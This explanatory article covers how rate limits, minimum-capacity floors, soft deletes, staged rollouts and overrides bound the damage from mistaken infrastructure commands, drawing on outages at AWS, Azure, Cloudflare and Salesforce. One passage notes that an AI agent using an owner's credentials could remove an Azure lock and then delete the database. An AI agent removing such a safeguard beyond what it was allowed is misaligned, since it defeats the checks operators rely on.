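# Rate limits and minimum-capacity floors in infrastructure administration tools

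## What the limits are and how they bound damage

Rate limits and minimum-capacity floors are safeguards in the software that companies use to run large computer systems. A rate limit caps how many changes the software can make in a given time. A minimum-capacity floor prevents the software from reducing the number of working servers, or working copies of a program, below a set level. Several companies added such limits after an outage in which a tool carried out a mistaken command exactly as given. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, now use the same kinds of tools, so companies have to decide how much to rely on limits in the software and how much on the judgment of the agent or the person in charge.

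### Operator tools and routine removal

An operator tool is software that staff, scripts or AI agents use to change running infrastructure, for instance a command that removes servers. According to a Google chapter on the history of its automation, this work includes creating user accounts, bringing groups of machines into and out of service, decommissioning hardware, releasing new versions of programs and changing settings. Much of this work involves removing things. At Google, thousands of machines enter service, leave it or go for repair every day without any effort from staff. Removing and replacing capacity is also a core process at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to its *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), which describes an outage that began with one such removal.

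Deleting data is also routine. Google's *Data Integrity* explains that a service that respects its users' privacy has to let them delete what they have stored, and then has to destroy it within a reasonable time. Removing dangerous commands therefore can't make operator tools safe, because the dangerous command is often a routine one applied to too many things.

Staff usually tell a tool what to act on with a selector, such as a cluster name or a database query, and a mistake in the selector can produce a valid command that affects too many machines. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe two cases at Google. In one, an engineer tried to send a single rack of machines from the company's content delivery network (servers that hold copies of files close to users) for disk erasure, but a bug in the query sent every machine in the network,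 and the manual cleanup took two days. In the other, a script that sent retired network switches for decommissioning worked until its underlying data changed, and then it matched all the switches that were still distributing incoming traffic. Because the two causes have little in common, Perot and Schulman favor guarding the step where the damage happens rather than each of the many programs that might lead to it.

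### What each limit bounds

An encoded limit is one that software checks and enforces regardless of what the person or agent giving the command intends. Google has run a central service for such checks since 2009. Before acting, a program sends the service the name of the thing affected and the planned action, and gets back a yes or a no with a reason.

One of Perot and Schulman's sample rules lets at most 1 percent of the traffic-distributing switches in a data centre go to decommissioning per hour. This rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake and stop it. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk on Google's programme to keep people from directly changing running systems, say the purpose is to limit the potential immediate damage to a part of production. The limit slows the damage but does not cap the total. At 1 percent an hour, a mistake that goes unnoticed overnight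 removes about 8 percent of the switches, and one that goes unnoticed for a little over four days removes all of them.

A minimum-capacity floor limits the total capacity a mistake can remove, however long it runs. Perot and Schulman describe a similar limit for machines that are temporarily out of service, under which no more than 5 percent of the content delivery machines in a data centre may be rebooting at once. If those machines fail to come back, the process stops, so rebooting does not take down the other 95 percent.

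A deletion quota caps how many objects a process may delete in one run or period before it stops. It cuts short a sudden mass deletion but does much less against a recurring fault, because an hourly job gets a fresh quota each time it runs, and k runs under a quota of Q can delete k·Q objects. Google's chapter on data integrity contrasts a loss of nearly a million rows in one minute with a loss of ten rows a minute over weeks. The slower loss amounts to 14,400 rows a day, and a quota high enough for normal work could allow all of those deletions.

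Delayed deletion, or soft delete, lets someone undo a deletion for a set time. The software marks the data as deleted and hides it from ordinary use, and destroys it only when the time is up. According to Google, the usual delays are 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. Google Cloud's storage service defaults to seven days, during which a deleted object cannot be permanently deleted. When a customer deletes a whole project, Google Cloud keeps the relevant database tables for up to 30 days.

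Delaying permanent deletion makes a mistaken deletion reversible, but it doesn't cap how much a command can delete. The data still disappears from the running application at once, which can cause an outage. Holding deleted data takes up storage, and a long delay conflicts with the duty to destroy it. The delay must also be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. Google reports that most data integrity problems come to light within 60 days and sees little case for waiting longer. However, in its study of 19 data recoveries, the hardest ones involved slow corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released. Synchronised copies are no substitute for a delay, because the system passes a mistaken deletion on to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

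A circuit breaker halts a process when changes come too fast or reach too far. Perot and Schulman's version, which they call automatic braking, stops approving an action once recent approvals have caused trouble. For example, if upgrades have left some network switches broken, the service refuses further upgrades. Software can react before a person has read the alert, but only to trouble it can detect. In the decommissioning case above, the switches kept carrying traffic because they had received no signal that they were out of service, so a breaker that watched for broken switches would not have tripped.

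Configuration changes need a different protection, because a bad setting can disable every server without removing any. The usual one is a staged rollout, in which operators apply the change to a small part of the system and extend it only if that part stays healthy. A plain rate limit lacks this check and allows the next change once enough time has passed, even if the last one did harm. A staged rollout confines the damage to one stage only if the fault appears before the next stage begins, so waiting an hour between stages won't catch a fault that takes a day to appear.

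An override is a permitted way to set a limit aside, usually in an emergency. Perot and Schulman give the example of a security hole that operators have to patch across all machines faster than the normal rate allows. In their service, an override applies only to named things or actions, has a maximum duration and expires automatically. While an override is active, the operator may be working without any limit.

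### The token bucket and the bound on loss

Many rate limits use a token bucket, which is a counter that holds at most b tokens. Each removal uses one token, and the software adds r tokens a minute, up to the maximum of b. When the count reaches zero, the tool refuses or delays the next removal until another token arrives. After a quiet period the bucket is full, so b removals can go through at once, followed by no more than r a minute.

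AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes the limits on EC2, the company's service for renting out virtual servers. The bucket for terminating servers, which permanently gives them up, holds 1,000 tokens and refills at 20 a second. A customer can therefore terminate 1,000 servers at once and 1,200 in every minute after that. AWS says the limit is meant to maintain good performance and fair use among customers. It would not stop a customer with 800 servers from terminating them all by mistake, since a rate limit protects capacity only if the bucket size b and refill rate r are chosen with that capacity in mind.

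AWS keeps separate token buckets for requests and for the servers they affect, because a single request can cover many servers. A limit on requests alone would leave the number of affected servers almost unbounded.

With these quantities it is possible to work out the most that a faulty process can remove. Let N be the number of servers running when the fault begins, F the floor, and t the number of minutes until someone stops the process, counting the time it takes to notice, to find the cause and to act. The process can spend the tokens that are in the bucket at the start, which are b at most, and those that arrive in the meantime, which are r·t at most. That allows it b + r·t removals. The floor separately stops any removal that would leave fewer than F servers, which allows it N − F. Both limits apply at once, so the loss L can be no greater than the smaller of the two:

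L ≤ min(N − F, b + r·t)

Without the floor, F is zero, and the process can remove the last server after (N − b)/r minutes unless somebody stops it first. With a floor but no rate limit, the process can remove N − F servers before anyone could react. That leaves the service at its minimum, with no spare capacity if a machine fails for an unrelated reason. With neither limit, the process can remove all N servers.

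When both are in place, the rate limit bounds the damage for the first (N − F − b)/r minutes, and the floor bounds it after that. A team that reliably stops a bad process within that time is protected by the rate limit, but a team that might respond more slowly, such as on a Saturday night, depends on the floor.

The bound rests on some assumptions. Every removal has to pass through the same bucket and the same floor, because two tools with a bucket each can remove 2b + 2r·t servers between them. The floor has to apply to the right group, because a floor for a whole data centre would let a tool remove every server of one small service inside it. The software also has to read the state of the machines correctly. Google's chapter on automation describes a program that treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. Engineers had deliberately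 left that disk idle in one database cluster of several petabytes, and the program wiped the cluster, though other live copies existed. A floor that counted working machines by a similarly indirect sign could fail in the same way. Finally, L counts servers, which only approximates harm. If F is less than the service needs to carry its traffic, the service can go down even when the limit works exactly as designed.

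### Where a limit sits

An encoded limit can sit in the client program that someone runs, in the service interface (API) through which all programs make their requests, or on the resource itself. Its location determines which commands it applies to.

Terraform, a program made by HashiCorp, shows how a limit in the client works. Users describe the infrastructure they want in a text file, and Terraform creates, changes and destroys servers and databases to match. If a user adds the setting prevent_destroy to a database's description, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that database. But HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that the protection ends if the user removes the description from the file. Terraform destroys anything it has on record that is missing from the file, so the same edit also tells it to destroy the database. The setting exists only in Terraform's file, so it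 has no effect on someone who deletes the database through another program.

A limit in the API catches more, because every program has to go through the API. The EC2 limits apply equally to requests from the AWS web console, a command-line tool and other companies' software. Google's engineers do most administrative work with command-line tools, some of which can turn off a server. The company judged it too difficult and expensive to track every such tool and add protection to it, so it put a proxy in front of the running systems. The proxy checks commands against a written policy, logs them and then executes them. It can also limit their rate, so that restarts, for instance, take effect gradually.

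The proxy can enforce its limits because Google configured the target servers to refuse direct connections except in emergencies. Without that step, a proxy or central checking service would in practice be another limit in the client, restraining only programs written to call it.

A limit on the resource itself may not cover every route a command can take, though it seems the safest kind of limit. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, lets an administrator lock a server, a database or a whole group of resources. A delete lock on one resource also blocks the deletion of the group that contains it. But Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* explains that the lock covers only the control plane, the interface for managing resources, and not the data plane, the interface for using what is in them. Azure offers a command for deleting a shared file store through each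 interface. With the lock on, the control-plane command fails and the data-plane command succeeds.

### Permissions and approval prompts

An access permission determines who may perform an action. An encoded limit restricts how much people with that permission can do, or how fast they can do it. For example, an Azure lock overrides the permissions of every user, including the most privileged. Permissions alone offer little protection against honest mistakes, because the person who mistypes a cluster's name is normally someone whose job is to run that command.

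Permissions reduce the number of people who can make the mistake. Czapiński and Wolafka suppose that each engineer with dangerous access has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such outage among n engineers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is just under 1.4 percent for a team of 14 and more than 75 percent for 1,400. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, but it is hard to dispute that the risk grows with the number of engineers who have access. Encoded limits don't change the chance of a mistake, but they reduce the damage each one does.

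An approval prompt requires a person to confirm an action before it runs. Google uses a stricter form in which someone other than the requester must approve, and Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) names shutting down a service and deleting data as commands that need it. The software enforces the pause, but the decision depends on the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer who sees a plausible command but not the number of servers it matches can approve an error that a floor would have stopped. A reviewer can also catch errors that a floor would miss, such as the removal of a single wrong server.

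Google estimated from a sample of its own outage reports that its programme could have prevented or softened about 13 percent of the outages it considered. The programme combines permissions, second-person approval, safety checks and rate limits, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

The limits also depend on access controls, because somebody must have permission to change them. In Azure, users with the Owner or User Access Administrator role can delete a lock. An AI agent using an owner's credentials could remove the lock on a database and delete the database in two commands.

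## Amazon's limits on removing server capacity, 2017 and 2025

### The S3 outage of 28 February 2017

AWS customers store files in S3, the Simple Storage Service, and several other AWS services rely on it for their own storage. On 28 February 2017, the S3 team in the Northern Virginia region was investigating why the service's billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 AM Pacific time, according to AWS, an authorised team member followed an established playbook (written instructions for a known task) and ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that the billing process uses. The employee entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the tool removed more servers than intended.

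The extra servers supported two other subsystems. The index subsystem tracks every object in the region and its location, so S3 needs it for every request to read, list, store or delete an object. The placement subsystem allocates space for new objects and works only if the index does. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, during which S3 could not serve requests in the region.

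AWS designs these subsystems to lose significant capacity with little or no effect on customers. But it had not completely restarted either of them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since. Restarting them and checking the integrity of the metadata took longer than the company expected. By 12:26 PM the index had enough capacity to begin serving read, list and delete requests, and it recovered fully at 1:18 PM. The placement subsystem finished recovering at 1:54 PM, four hours and 17 minutes after the command, and customers could then store new objects normally again.

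Several services that depend on S3 also failed, including Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and the launch of new EC2 servers. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the dashboard's administration console depended on S3.

The subsystems could have lost some servers and kept running, but once capacity fell below a certain level, they needed a restart that took hours. Putting the servers back promptly would not have avoided that restart, so a limit had to stop removals before capacity fell that far.

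### The changes to the tool

AWS concluded that the tool had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. In the formula for the maximum loss, L ≤ min(N − F, b + r·t), the slower removal reduces the refill rate r, and perhaps the burst b, and the block sets the floor F.

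AWS also said it was auditing its other operational tools for similar checks. To shorten recovery, it brought forward work to split the index into cells, which are small partitions that engineers can test and restart separately.

AWS's summary doesn't give the new removal rate or the capacity floor. It also omits how many servers the employee meant to remove, how many the tool removed, and whether anyone can override the new limits. People outside the company therefore can't tell from the summary how much capacity a similar mistake could remove now.

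### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show what each change contributes. Suppose a subsystem has 1,000 servers and a floor of 700. The tool can remove 10 servers at once and five a minute after that. An operator who means to remove 40 servers types 400, and someone stops the process after 20 minutes.

| Limits in the tool | Servers lost after 20 minutes | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400, all at once | 600 |
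| Floor only | 300, all at once | 700 |
| Rate limit only | 110 | 890 |
| Floor and rate limit | 110 | 890 |

With both limits, the loss after 20 minutes is 110 servers, the smaller of 1,000 − 700 = 300 and 10 + 5 × 20 = 110. The floor stops further removals only after 58 minutes, when the process has removed 300 servers. Without the floor, the process would finish removing all 400 after 78 minutes.

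The rate limit adds little delay to ordinary work. The intended removal of 40 servers would take six minutes, because 10 go at once and the other 30 follow at five a minute. The operator can also use the timing to spot a mistake, since a job that should take six minutes and is still running after ten has probably gone wrong. With a limit of one removal a minute after the first 10, the mistaken command would have removed only 30 servers after 20 minutes, but the correct command would have taken half an hour.

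The number of servers lost also depends on when the tool checks the floor. If it checks the whole command before starting, it can reject the request to remove 400 servers, because only 600 would remain, and remove none. If it checks before each removal, it stops after 300. AWS's description of its safeguard fits either method.

Some mistakes would still leave capacity above the floor. If the operator types 240 instead of 40, for example, 760 servers would remain, and only the rate limit would give anyone time to step in.

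### Setting the floor

A floor has to leave enough servers to carry the busiest traffic, plus some spares for unrelated failures. If D is the peak demand, c the demand that one server can handle and s the number of spare servers, the floor should be at least D/c + s. For example, a service that peaks at 62,000 requests a second, with servers that handle 100 each, needs 620 servers. With 80 spares, the floor is 700. A system like the S3 index needs a full restart if it loses too much capacity, so its floor must also stay above the level at which that happens, which may be higher than the level that traffic requires.

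Setting the floor very high causes a different problem. With a floor of 980, the tool would block the routine removal of 40 servers from 1,000. Staff would then need an override for ordinary maintenance, and once they used it by habit, the floor would provide little protection.

The floor can be a fixed number or a percentage. AWS offers customers the same choice for health thresholds in its load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers. AWS's *Using load balancer target group health thresholds to improve availability* suggests a fixed number for customers who have measured the minimum they need, and a percentage for those whose number of servers varies. Customers can set both, and whichever is crossed first takes effect. If the thresholds are five servers and 30 percent, a group of ten servers crosses the first when fewer than five are healthy, and a group of 30 crosses the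 second when fewer than nine are.

A percentage floor in a removal tool needs a stable baseline. If the tool keeps 70 percent of whatever is running when each command starts, three commands in a row can take 1,000 servers down to 700, then 490, then 343.

Each subsystem also needs its own floor. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 servers run billing, 150 run the index and 50 run placement. A floor of 700 on the total would let the tool remove every index and placement server, and storage would be down with 800 servers still running. This is close to what happened in 2017, when a command aimed at one subsystem removed servers that supported two others. AWS's safeguard covers "any subsystem", so it avoids this problem as long as the tool has an accurate record of which servers support which subsystem.

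### The claim that the change "will prevent" a repeat

AWS wrote that the change "will prevent an incorrect input from triggering a similar event". The claim is plausible for this one tool. If the floor is above the restart level and the tool counts servers correctly, no number an operator types can take a subsystem below that level. More staff training could only have made the mistake less likely.

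The claim covers only wrong inputs to the tool that AWS changed, and AWS was still auditing its other tools at the time. It also depends on AWS raising the floor as the service grows, and AWS had already underestimated the effect of growth once, when the restart took longer than expected. AWS published no test results for the new safeguards alongside the claim.

### The load balancers in October 2025

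Eight years later, AWS again lost capacity it needed in the same region, this time without a typing error. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a fault at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in the DNS records of DynamoDB, the company's database service. (DNS, the Domain Name System, translates a service's name into the network addresses that computers connect to.) Engineers restored the records by 2:25 AM, but by then other systems that depended on DynamoDB had fallen behind, including the EC2 system that manages the physical servers. When that system recovered at 5:28 AM, it left a backlog for the system that gives new virtual servers their network settings.

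That backlog affected AWS's Network Load Balancer service. A separate health-check subsystem regularly tests the load balancer's machines and takes any that fail out of service. In the early morning, the subsystem began bringing new virtual servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some health checks then failed even though the load balancer's machines and the customers' servers behind them were healthy.

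The results alternated between failing and passing, so the automation kept taking machines out of DNS and putting them back. This extra work overloaded the health-check subsystem and delayed its checks, which triggered automatic failover between Availability Zones, the isolated groups of data centres within a region. Failover removes a whole zone's capacity from a load balancer that spans several zones. When the remaining zones could not carry an application's traffic, its users got connection errors.

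The errors began at 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover for the load balancers, which returned the healthy machines to service and ended the errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered. During those four and a half hours, customers would have had no automatic failover if a zone had actually failed.

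Engineers stopped the automation four hours and six minutes after the first errors, and two hours and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem. In the worked example, an unchecked process would reach the minimum-capacity floor within the first hour. Even a company with AWS's staff and monitoring can't rely on a rate limit alone to limit the damage until someone works out what is wrong.

Some of the removals were also harder to undo. From 7:04 AM, the failed health checks caused automation to terminate servers in Lambda's internal systems. AWS couldn't readily replace them because it was still having trouble launching EC2 servers, so it restricted some kinds of Lambda requests to protect the most urgent ones. Lambda had enough capacity again only by 11:27 AM, almost two hours after the load balancers recovered. There is good reason to limit terminations more tightly than routing changes,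 because a terminated server needs a replacement, while a server removed from DNS is still running and can return at once.

### The velocity control mechanism

After the outage, AWS said it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit the capacity that a single Network Load Balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. The 2017 change also limited capacity removal, but here automation starts the removal. AWS gave no numbers. The word "velocity" suggests a rate limit, but the description could also fit a cap on the total capacity removed.

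A limit on each load balancer suits a customer whose application sits behind a single one. It does not limit the total capacity removed across the region, because a false signal that reaches 1,000 load balancers could make each remove its full allowance at once.

At AWS's re:Invent conference later that year, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described the outage in more detail. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard discussed only the database fault, so he didn't explain how the load-balancer control works or say whether it is in use.

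AWS also uses the term "velocity control" in its advice to customers. In *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, Haken describes a setup in which every server records its health in a table and a separate program reads the table every minute. The program marks a server for replacement if it has reported a fault or has reported nothing for five minutes. Haken recommends adding velocity control in case a bug or a wrong setting makes the program terminate too many servers. For example, the program might terminate only one server a minute and alert a person if it tries to terminate more. At that rate, terminating a group of 30 servers because of a false signal would take about half an hour, and somebody would get an alert near the start.

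### The cost of removing capacity slowly

The same limit also slows the removal of machines that really are broken. If all 30 servers in Haken's setup failed, replacing them would take about half an hour unless the person who got the alert stepped in.

Limits on removing capacity from a load balancer can cause requests to fail. Twilio's *How to use Health Checks to improve AWS Load Balancer Resiliency* gives a customer's example. Under the default setup it describes, DNS stopped sending traffic to a zone only when more than 80 percent of the checks on that zone failed, so a zone that was dropping half its traffic could stay in service. With traffic split evenly over three zones, a third of the requests went to the bad zone and half of those failed, so 16.7 percent of all requests were lost. Twilio considered that unacceptable for many uses and built its own health checks.

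A broken server can cause more than its share of requests to fail, because many load balancers send each new request to the server with the fewest in progress. Cui, in *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, a summary of an article by the AWS engineer David Yanacek, points out that a server that rejects requests instantly always looks idle, so it receives more of them than the healthy servers do. One remedy is to delay failed responses until they take as long as an average successful one.

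Operators sometimes need to remove a whole zone quickly. According to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*, a data centre in Northern Virginia overheated in 2026, some of the hardware in one zone lost power, and AWS shifted traffic away from that zone. If a limit had allowed the load balancers to remove only a small part of the zone at a time, they might have kept sending requests to the failing hardware.

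One compromise is to let automation remove one full zone but not a second. AWS applies this rule in a feature that automatically moves customers' traffic out of a zone that appears impaired. The rule allows a fast response when one zone really fails, and it limits the loss from a false signal to one zone. However, it protects an application only if the other zones have enough spare capacity. With three equal zones, losing one raises the load on each of the others by half, so each zone must normally run at no more than two thirds of its capacity.

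### Health checks that stop removing servers

According to Cui's summary, Yanacek advises that automation should stop sending traffic to a single bad server but keep serving if the entire fleet appears to be in trouble. The reasoning is that some problems, such as a corrupt disk, affect servers independently, while others, such as the failure of a shared database, affect them together. Suppose each of 30 servers independently has a 1 percent chance of being broken. The chance that half or more are broken at once is less than one in a billion billion. If half of them fail their health checks together, the failures almost certainly have a common cause, which may be the check itself.

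Servers that raise alarms for a common reason may still be broken, since a faulty release can break all of them. But removing them helps only if there are enough good servers elsewhere to take over the work. If there aren't, leaving them in service does little harm, and helps a lot if the alarm is false. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, also slows its removals when many machines in a zone look unhealthy.

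AWS's load balancers have a version of this rule called fail open. When every server in a group fails its health checks, the load balancer sends traffic to all of them. Route 53, AWS's DNS service, similarly treats every record as healthy when they all appear unhealthy. In November 2022, AWS announced in *Elastic Load Balancing capabilities for application availability* that customers could set their own minimum number of healthy servers in a zone.

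That minimum works differently from the floor AWS added in 2017. AWS gives an example with three zones of ten servers each and two thresholds that have opposite effects. When fewer than five servers in a zone are healthy, DNS failover removes the whole zone, including its working servers. If fewer than three are healthy and traffic is still arriving, perhaps because users' computers have kept the old address, the load balancer fails open and sends traffic to all ten. Raising the first threshold therefore removes capacity sooner, and raising the second makes the load balancer ignore health checks sooner.

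These rules also leave a gap. If every zone looks unhealthy, DNS fails open and keeps returning the addresses of all of them. If only two of three zones look unhealthy, DNS doesn't fail open, and the third zone gets three times its usual traffic. A limit on removals would help most when a false signal has removed enough capacity to cause an overload but not enough to trigger fail open.

Cui reports that Amazon's engineers are wary of relying on fail open because they are sceptical of behaviour they cannot fully reason about or test. Where no such circuit breaker exists, they let the load balancer run only simple checks on each server. A separate monitoring system tests the servers' connections to databases and other services, and it stops taking drastic action and calls a person when set thresholds are reached.

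Haken explains why those tests should not be connected to anything that can terminate servers. Suppose a customer sets EC2 Auto Scaling, the AWS service that replaces failed servers, to use a health check that queries a database. If the database has a brief fault, every server fails the check at once. The load balancer fails open and keeps using the servers, but Auto Scaling starts to terminate them. The customer then has to wait for new servers to start and pass their checks, which could take far longer than the database fault itself.

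Health checks can also fail when the service is healthy. InfoQ's *High Availability Is Not Resilience* describes a case in which a routine upgrade of an encryption protocol broke the Route 53 health checks for a region. A content delivery network stopped sending traffic to the healthy region, while the internal dashboards showed nothing wrong.

Waiting before acting on a change in a server's health would address the alternating health check results of October 2025. AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* lists over-sensitive failure detection and the lack of a waiting period before traffic returns as common mistakes. With a waiting period, a server must stay healthy for a while before it returns to service, so it can't go in and out with every check. But after a false alarm, the waiting period also keeps healthy servers out for longer, which worsens any capacity shortage.

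### A check that had gone out of date

In the DNS fault that began the outage, the system did check whether its action was safe, so the lesson for encoded limits is different. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and automation keeps their addresses up to date in DNS. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the load balancers and the share of traffic for each. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run in separate zones so that the work continues if one fails.

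Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then goes through DynamoDB's network names one by one. A lock lets only one Enactor update a name at a time, and the others wait and retry. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. According to Kazuya's transcript of his talk, Howard illustrated this with made-up numbers, in which the slow Enactor was still working on plan 110 when another had finished applying plan 145.

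The faster Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At about the same time, the slow one got the lock and wrote its old plan over the new one for DynamoDB's main address in the region. Its check had been correct when it ran, but newer plans had since gone into use. The clean-up then deleted the old plan because of its age, even though it was now in use, and left the main address with no load balancers behind it.

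The automation could not repair this. With each update, it also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that operators could roll back. The previous plan no longer existed, so every new update failed and engineers had to fix the records by hand. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post on Howard's talk, notes that the redundant Enactors, the lock, the clean-up and the rollback pointer were all meant to make the system more reliable.

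A capacity floor can fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 servers are running with a floor of 700, and two operators each ask to remove 200 at the same moment. Each command calculates that 800 servers would remain, so both go ahead and leave only 600.

A rate limit can make this worse, because it lengthens the time between the check and the last removal. Under the limits of the worked example, removing 200 servers takes 38 minutes. In that time other servers may fail or another tool may remove some, and a check made at the start would miss both. The tool therefore has to check the floor again before each removal, and to do the check and the removal as a single step so that no other command can run between them.

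Each update by DynamoDB's automation confirmed in the same transaction that the Enactor still held its lock, and changed nothing if it didn't. The transaction did not check the plan's age. Checking it there could have stopped the old plan from overwriting the new one. Even after the overwrite, a floor on the number of addresses could have stopped the clean-up from deleting the last ones in use.

AWS had a fix running in all its regions by 28 October. To test it, engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets software search the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a rule. They found that the original design was correct and that later changes to the code introduced the fault. Surfing Complexity points out that a formal check at the design stage would therefore not have found it.

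Howard also said that most of the new plans came from routine changes, such as adding capacity, that could have waited hours. If the Planner had produced fewer plans, the slow Enactor would not have fallen so many versions behind, and the fault would have stayed hidden. His team considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, such as moving traffic out of a failing zone. But staff would seldom use the fast lane, so they could not be sure it would work when they needed it, whereas every routine change would test a single shared lane.

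## Azure Storage 2014 and Salesforce 2021: staged changes and emergency overrides

Microsoft and Salesforce both had a slow, careful procedure for changing their running systems, and both had a large outage when an engineer bypassed it. Microsoft's tool didn't enforce the procedure, so the engineer could skip it. The Salesforce engineer used an official emergency procedure when there was no emergency.

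### The Azure Storage outage of 18 November 2014

Azure Storage holds customers' data, and Azure's virtual servers depend on it. According to Microsoft Azure's *Final Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Areas* (2014), the written procedure was the same for new code and changed settings. Engineers tested a change internally, then in a pre-production environment with realistic workloads, then on a small slice of the production servers, and then on progressively larger slices while they watched the health checks. Microsoft calls this flighting. It groups its regions in pairs, such as West Europe and North Europe, and chose the slices so that a new fault would reach only one region of a pair.

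The outage began with new code to reduce the processor load on the Table front ends, the servers that handle requests for one type of storage. Engineers released the code in the usual steps, disabled by a setting. They then turned it on in the two test environments and for part of production, where it ran for several weeks. Table storage became faster, and some known customer problems went away.

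When Microsoft decided to turn the code on everywhere, the engineer skipped the slices, believing that the risk was low after several weeks in production. The code was also turned on by mistake for the Blob front ends, which handle a different type of storage and had not been part of the validation. A bug there put some servers into an infinite loop, so they could no longer answer requests.

Monitoring alerted engineers within minutes, and they reversed the change worldwide within half an hour of the start. The reversal protected many Blob front ends that had not yet hit the bug. Servers already in the loop couldn't accept the corrected setting, so engineers had to restart them. Most of the disruption occurred in the five hours before 05:50 UTC on 19 November. Storage did not fully recover until 10:50, and the automated repair of virtual servers continued until 21 November.

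Several weeks of good results on Table front ends gave the engineer reasonable grounds to trust the change, but the command also reached Blob front ends, which those results did not cover. A change's record is evidence about the change an engineer means to make, which may differ from the one they type. Running the command on a small slice first would have tested it as typed, including the wrong target.

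Microsoft said it had "clear operating guidelines" before the outage, but its deployment tooling "relied on human decisions and protocol". After the outage, it halted all configuration changes while it examined its tools, then updated the deployment system to enforce testing and flighting for both code and settings. AWS later made a similar change to its capacity-removal tool after the S3 outage. Microsoft's enforcement applies to "standard" updates, but the company did not explain what makes an update non-standard or who decides.

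### A staged rollout as a rate limit on change

A minimum-capacity floor would not have stopped the Azure change. The looping front ends were still running, so a count of running servers would not have dropped. A floor based on health checks could have detected the lost capacity, but only after the setting had reached the servers and some had stopped accepting corrections.

Operators have to try a new setting on a few servers first because nobody can calculate in advance how many it will break, whereas a tool that removes servers can calculate beforehand how many will remain.

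A staged rollout is a rate limit on exposure, because it caps how many servers receive an unproven change in a given time. Suppose an operator applies a change to 1 percent of the servers, then to 5, 25 and 100 percent, with an hour between steps, so that the rollout takes three hours. After ten minutes, the staged rollout would have changed 1 percent of the servers, while a constant rate limit over the same three hours would have changed between 5 and 6 percent. The staged rollout exposes the fewest servers at the start, when the operator knows least about the change.

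The damage depends on how long the fault takes to appear. Stage i begins at time T(i) and covers a fraction f(i) of N servers. If the rollout stops as soon as the fault appears, a fault that appears after a delay d can reach f(j)·N servers, where j is the last stage that began before d. With 10,000 servers and the schedule above, a fault that appears after ten minutes reaches 100 servers, one that appears after 90 minutes reaches 500, and one that takes more than three hours reaches all of them.

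A small stage can also miss a fault that affects only some servers. If each server independently has a 10 percent chance of failing after the change, the chance that at least one fails is about 41 percent in a stage of five servers and about 96 percent in a stage of 30.

A larger stage or a longer wait does not help if the stage contains none of the servers that the fault affects. Azure's weeks of testing on Table front ends could not have revealed a bug that appeared only on Blob front ends. A deployment system could guard against this by blocking a change from reaching any type of server that no earlier stage included.

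Eleven years after the Azure outage, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. It released software in stages, but it sent some settings to its whole network at once. On 5 December 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a global configuration change caused a 25-minute outage that affected an estimated 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. It was Cloudflare's second major outage in less than three weeks.

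In 2026 Cloudflare completed a programme to prevent such outages. A new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses the change if they are bad. Teams could stage changes before, but doing so took each team considerable work, and they did it inconsistently. Snapstone stages changes by default, though only for the kinds of configuration that teams have brought into the system. Some services also have separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes go first to the copy for customers on the free plan.

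### The Salesforce outage of 11 May 2021

In May 2021 Salesforce, which provides online software for sales and customer service, needed DNS to work between a data centre in Australia and a new environment that was due for maintenance. It made the change with a script it had used for three years without trouble, according to iTnews' *Failed DNS server restarts caused Salesforce outage*, which summarises the company's final analysis.

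The script sent new settings to the DNS servers and restarted the DNS program on each one. The program keeps a small file to show that it is running, and it should delete that file when it shuts down. This time the stop command did not wait long enough for the program to finish, so the start-up script found the file, treated the program as still running and exited. The change had gone to DNS servers in every Salesforce data centre, and many of those servers were left with no DNS program running.

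Salesforce learned of the disruption at 21:08 UTC and declared it over at 02:20, according to the company's status text, reprinted in Dutch IT Leaders' *Salesforce cloud services even niet beschikbaar door DNS-probleem* (2021). Users couldn't log in to the main services, and customers couldn't file support cases. The specialists who could repair the DNS servers needed help from other teams to get access to them, and then restarted the DNS services by hand. Salesforce counted its subsidiary Heroku as clear at 00:53, but Heroku's *Degraded services around Salesforce* (2021), a log kept during the outage, shows that some accounts couldn't log in until 01:18.

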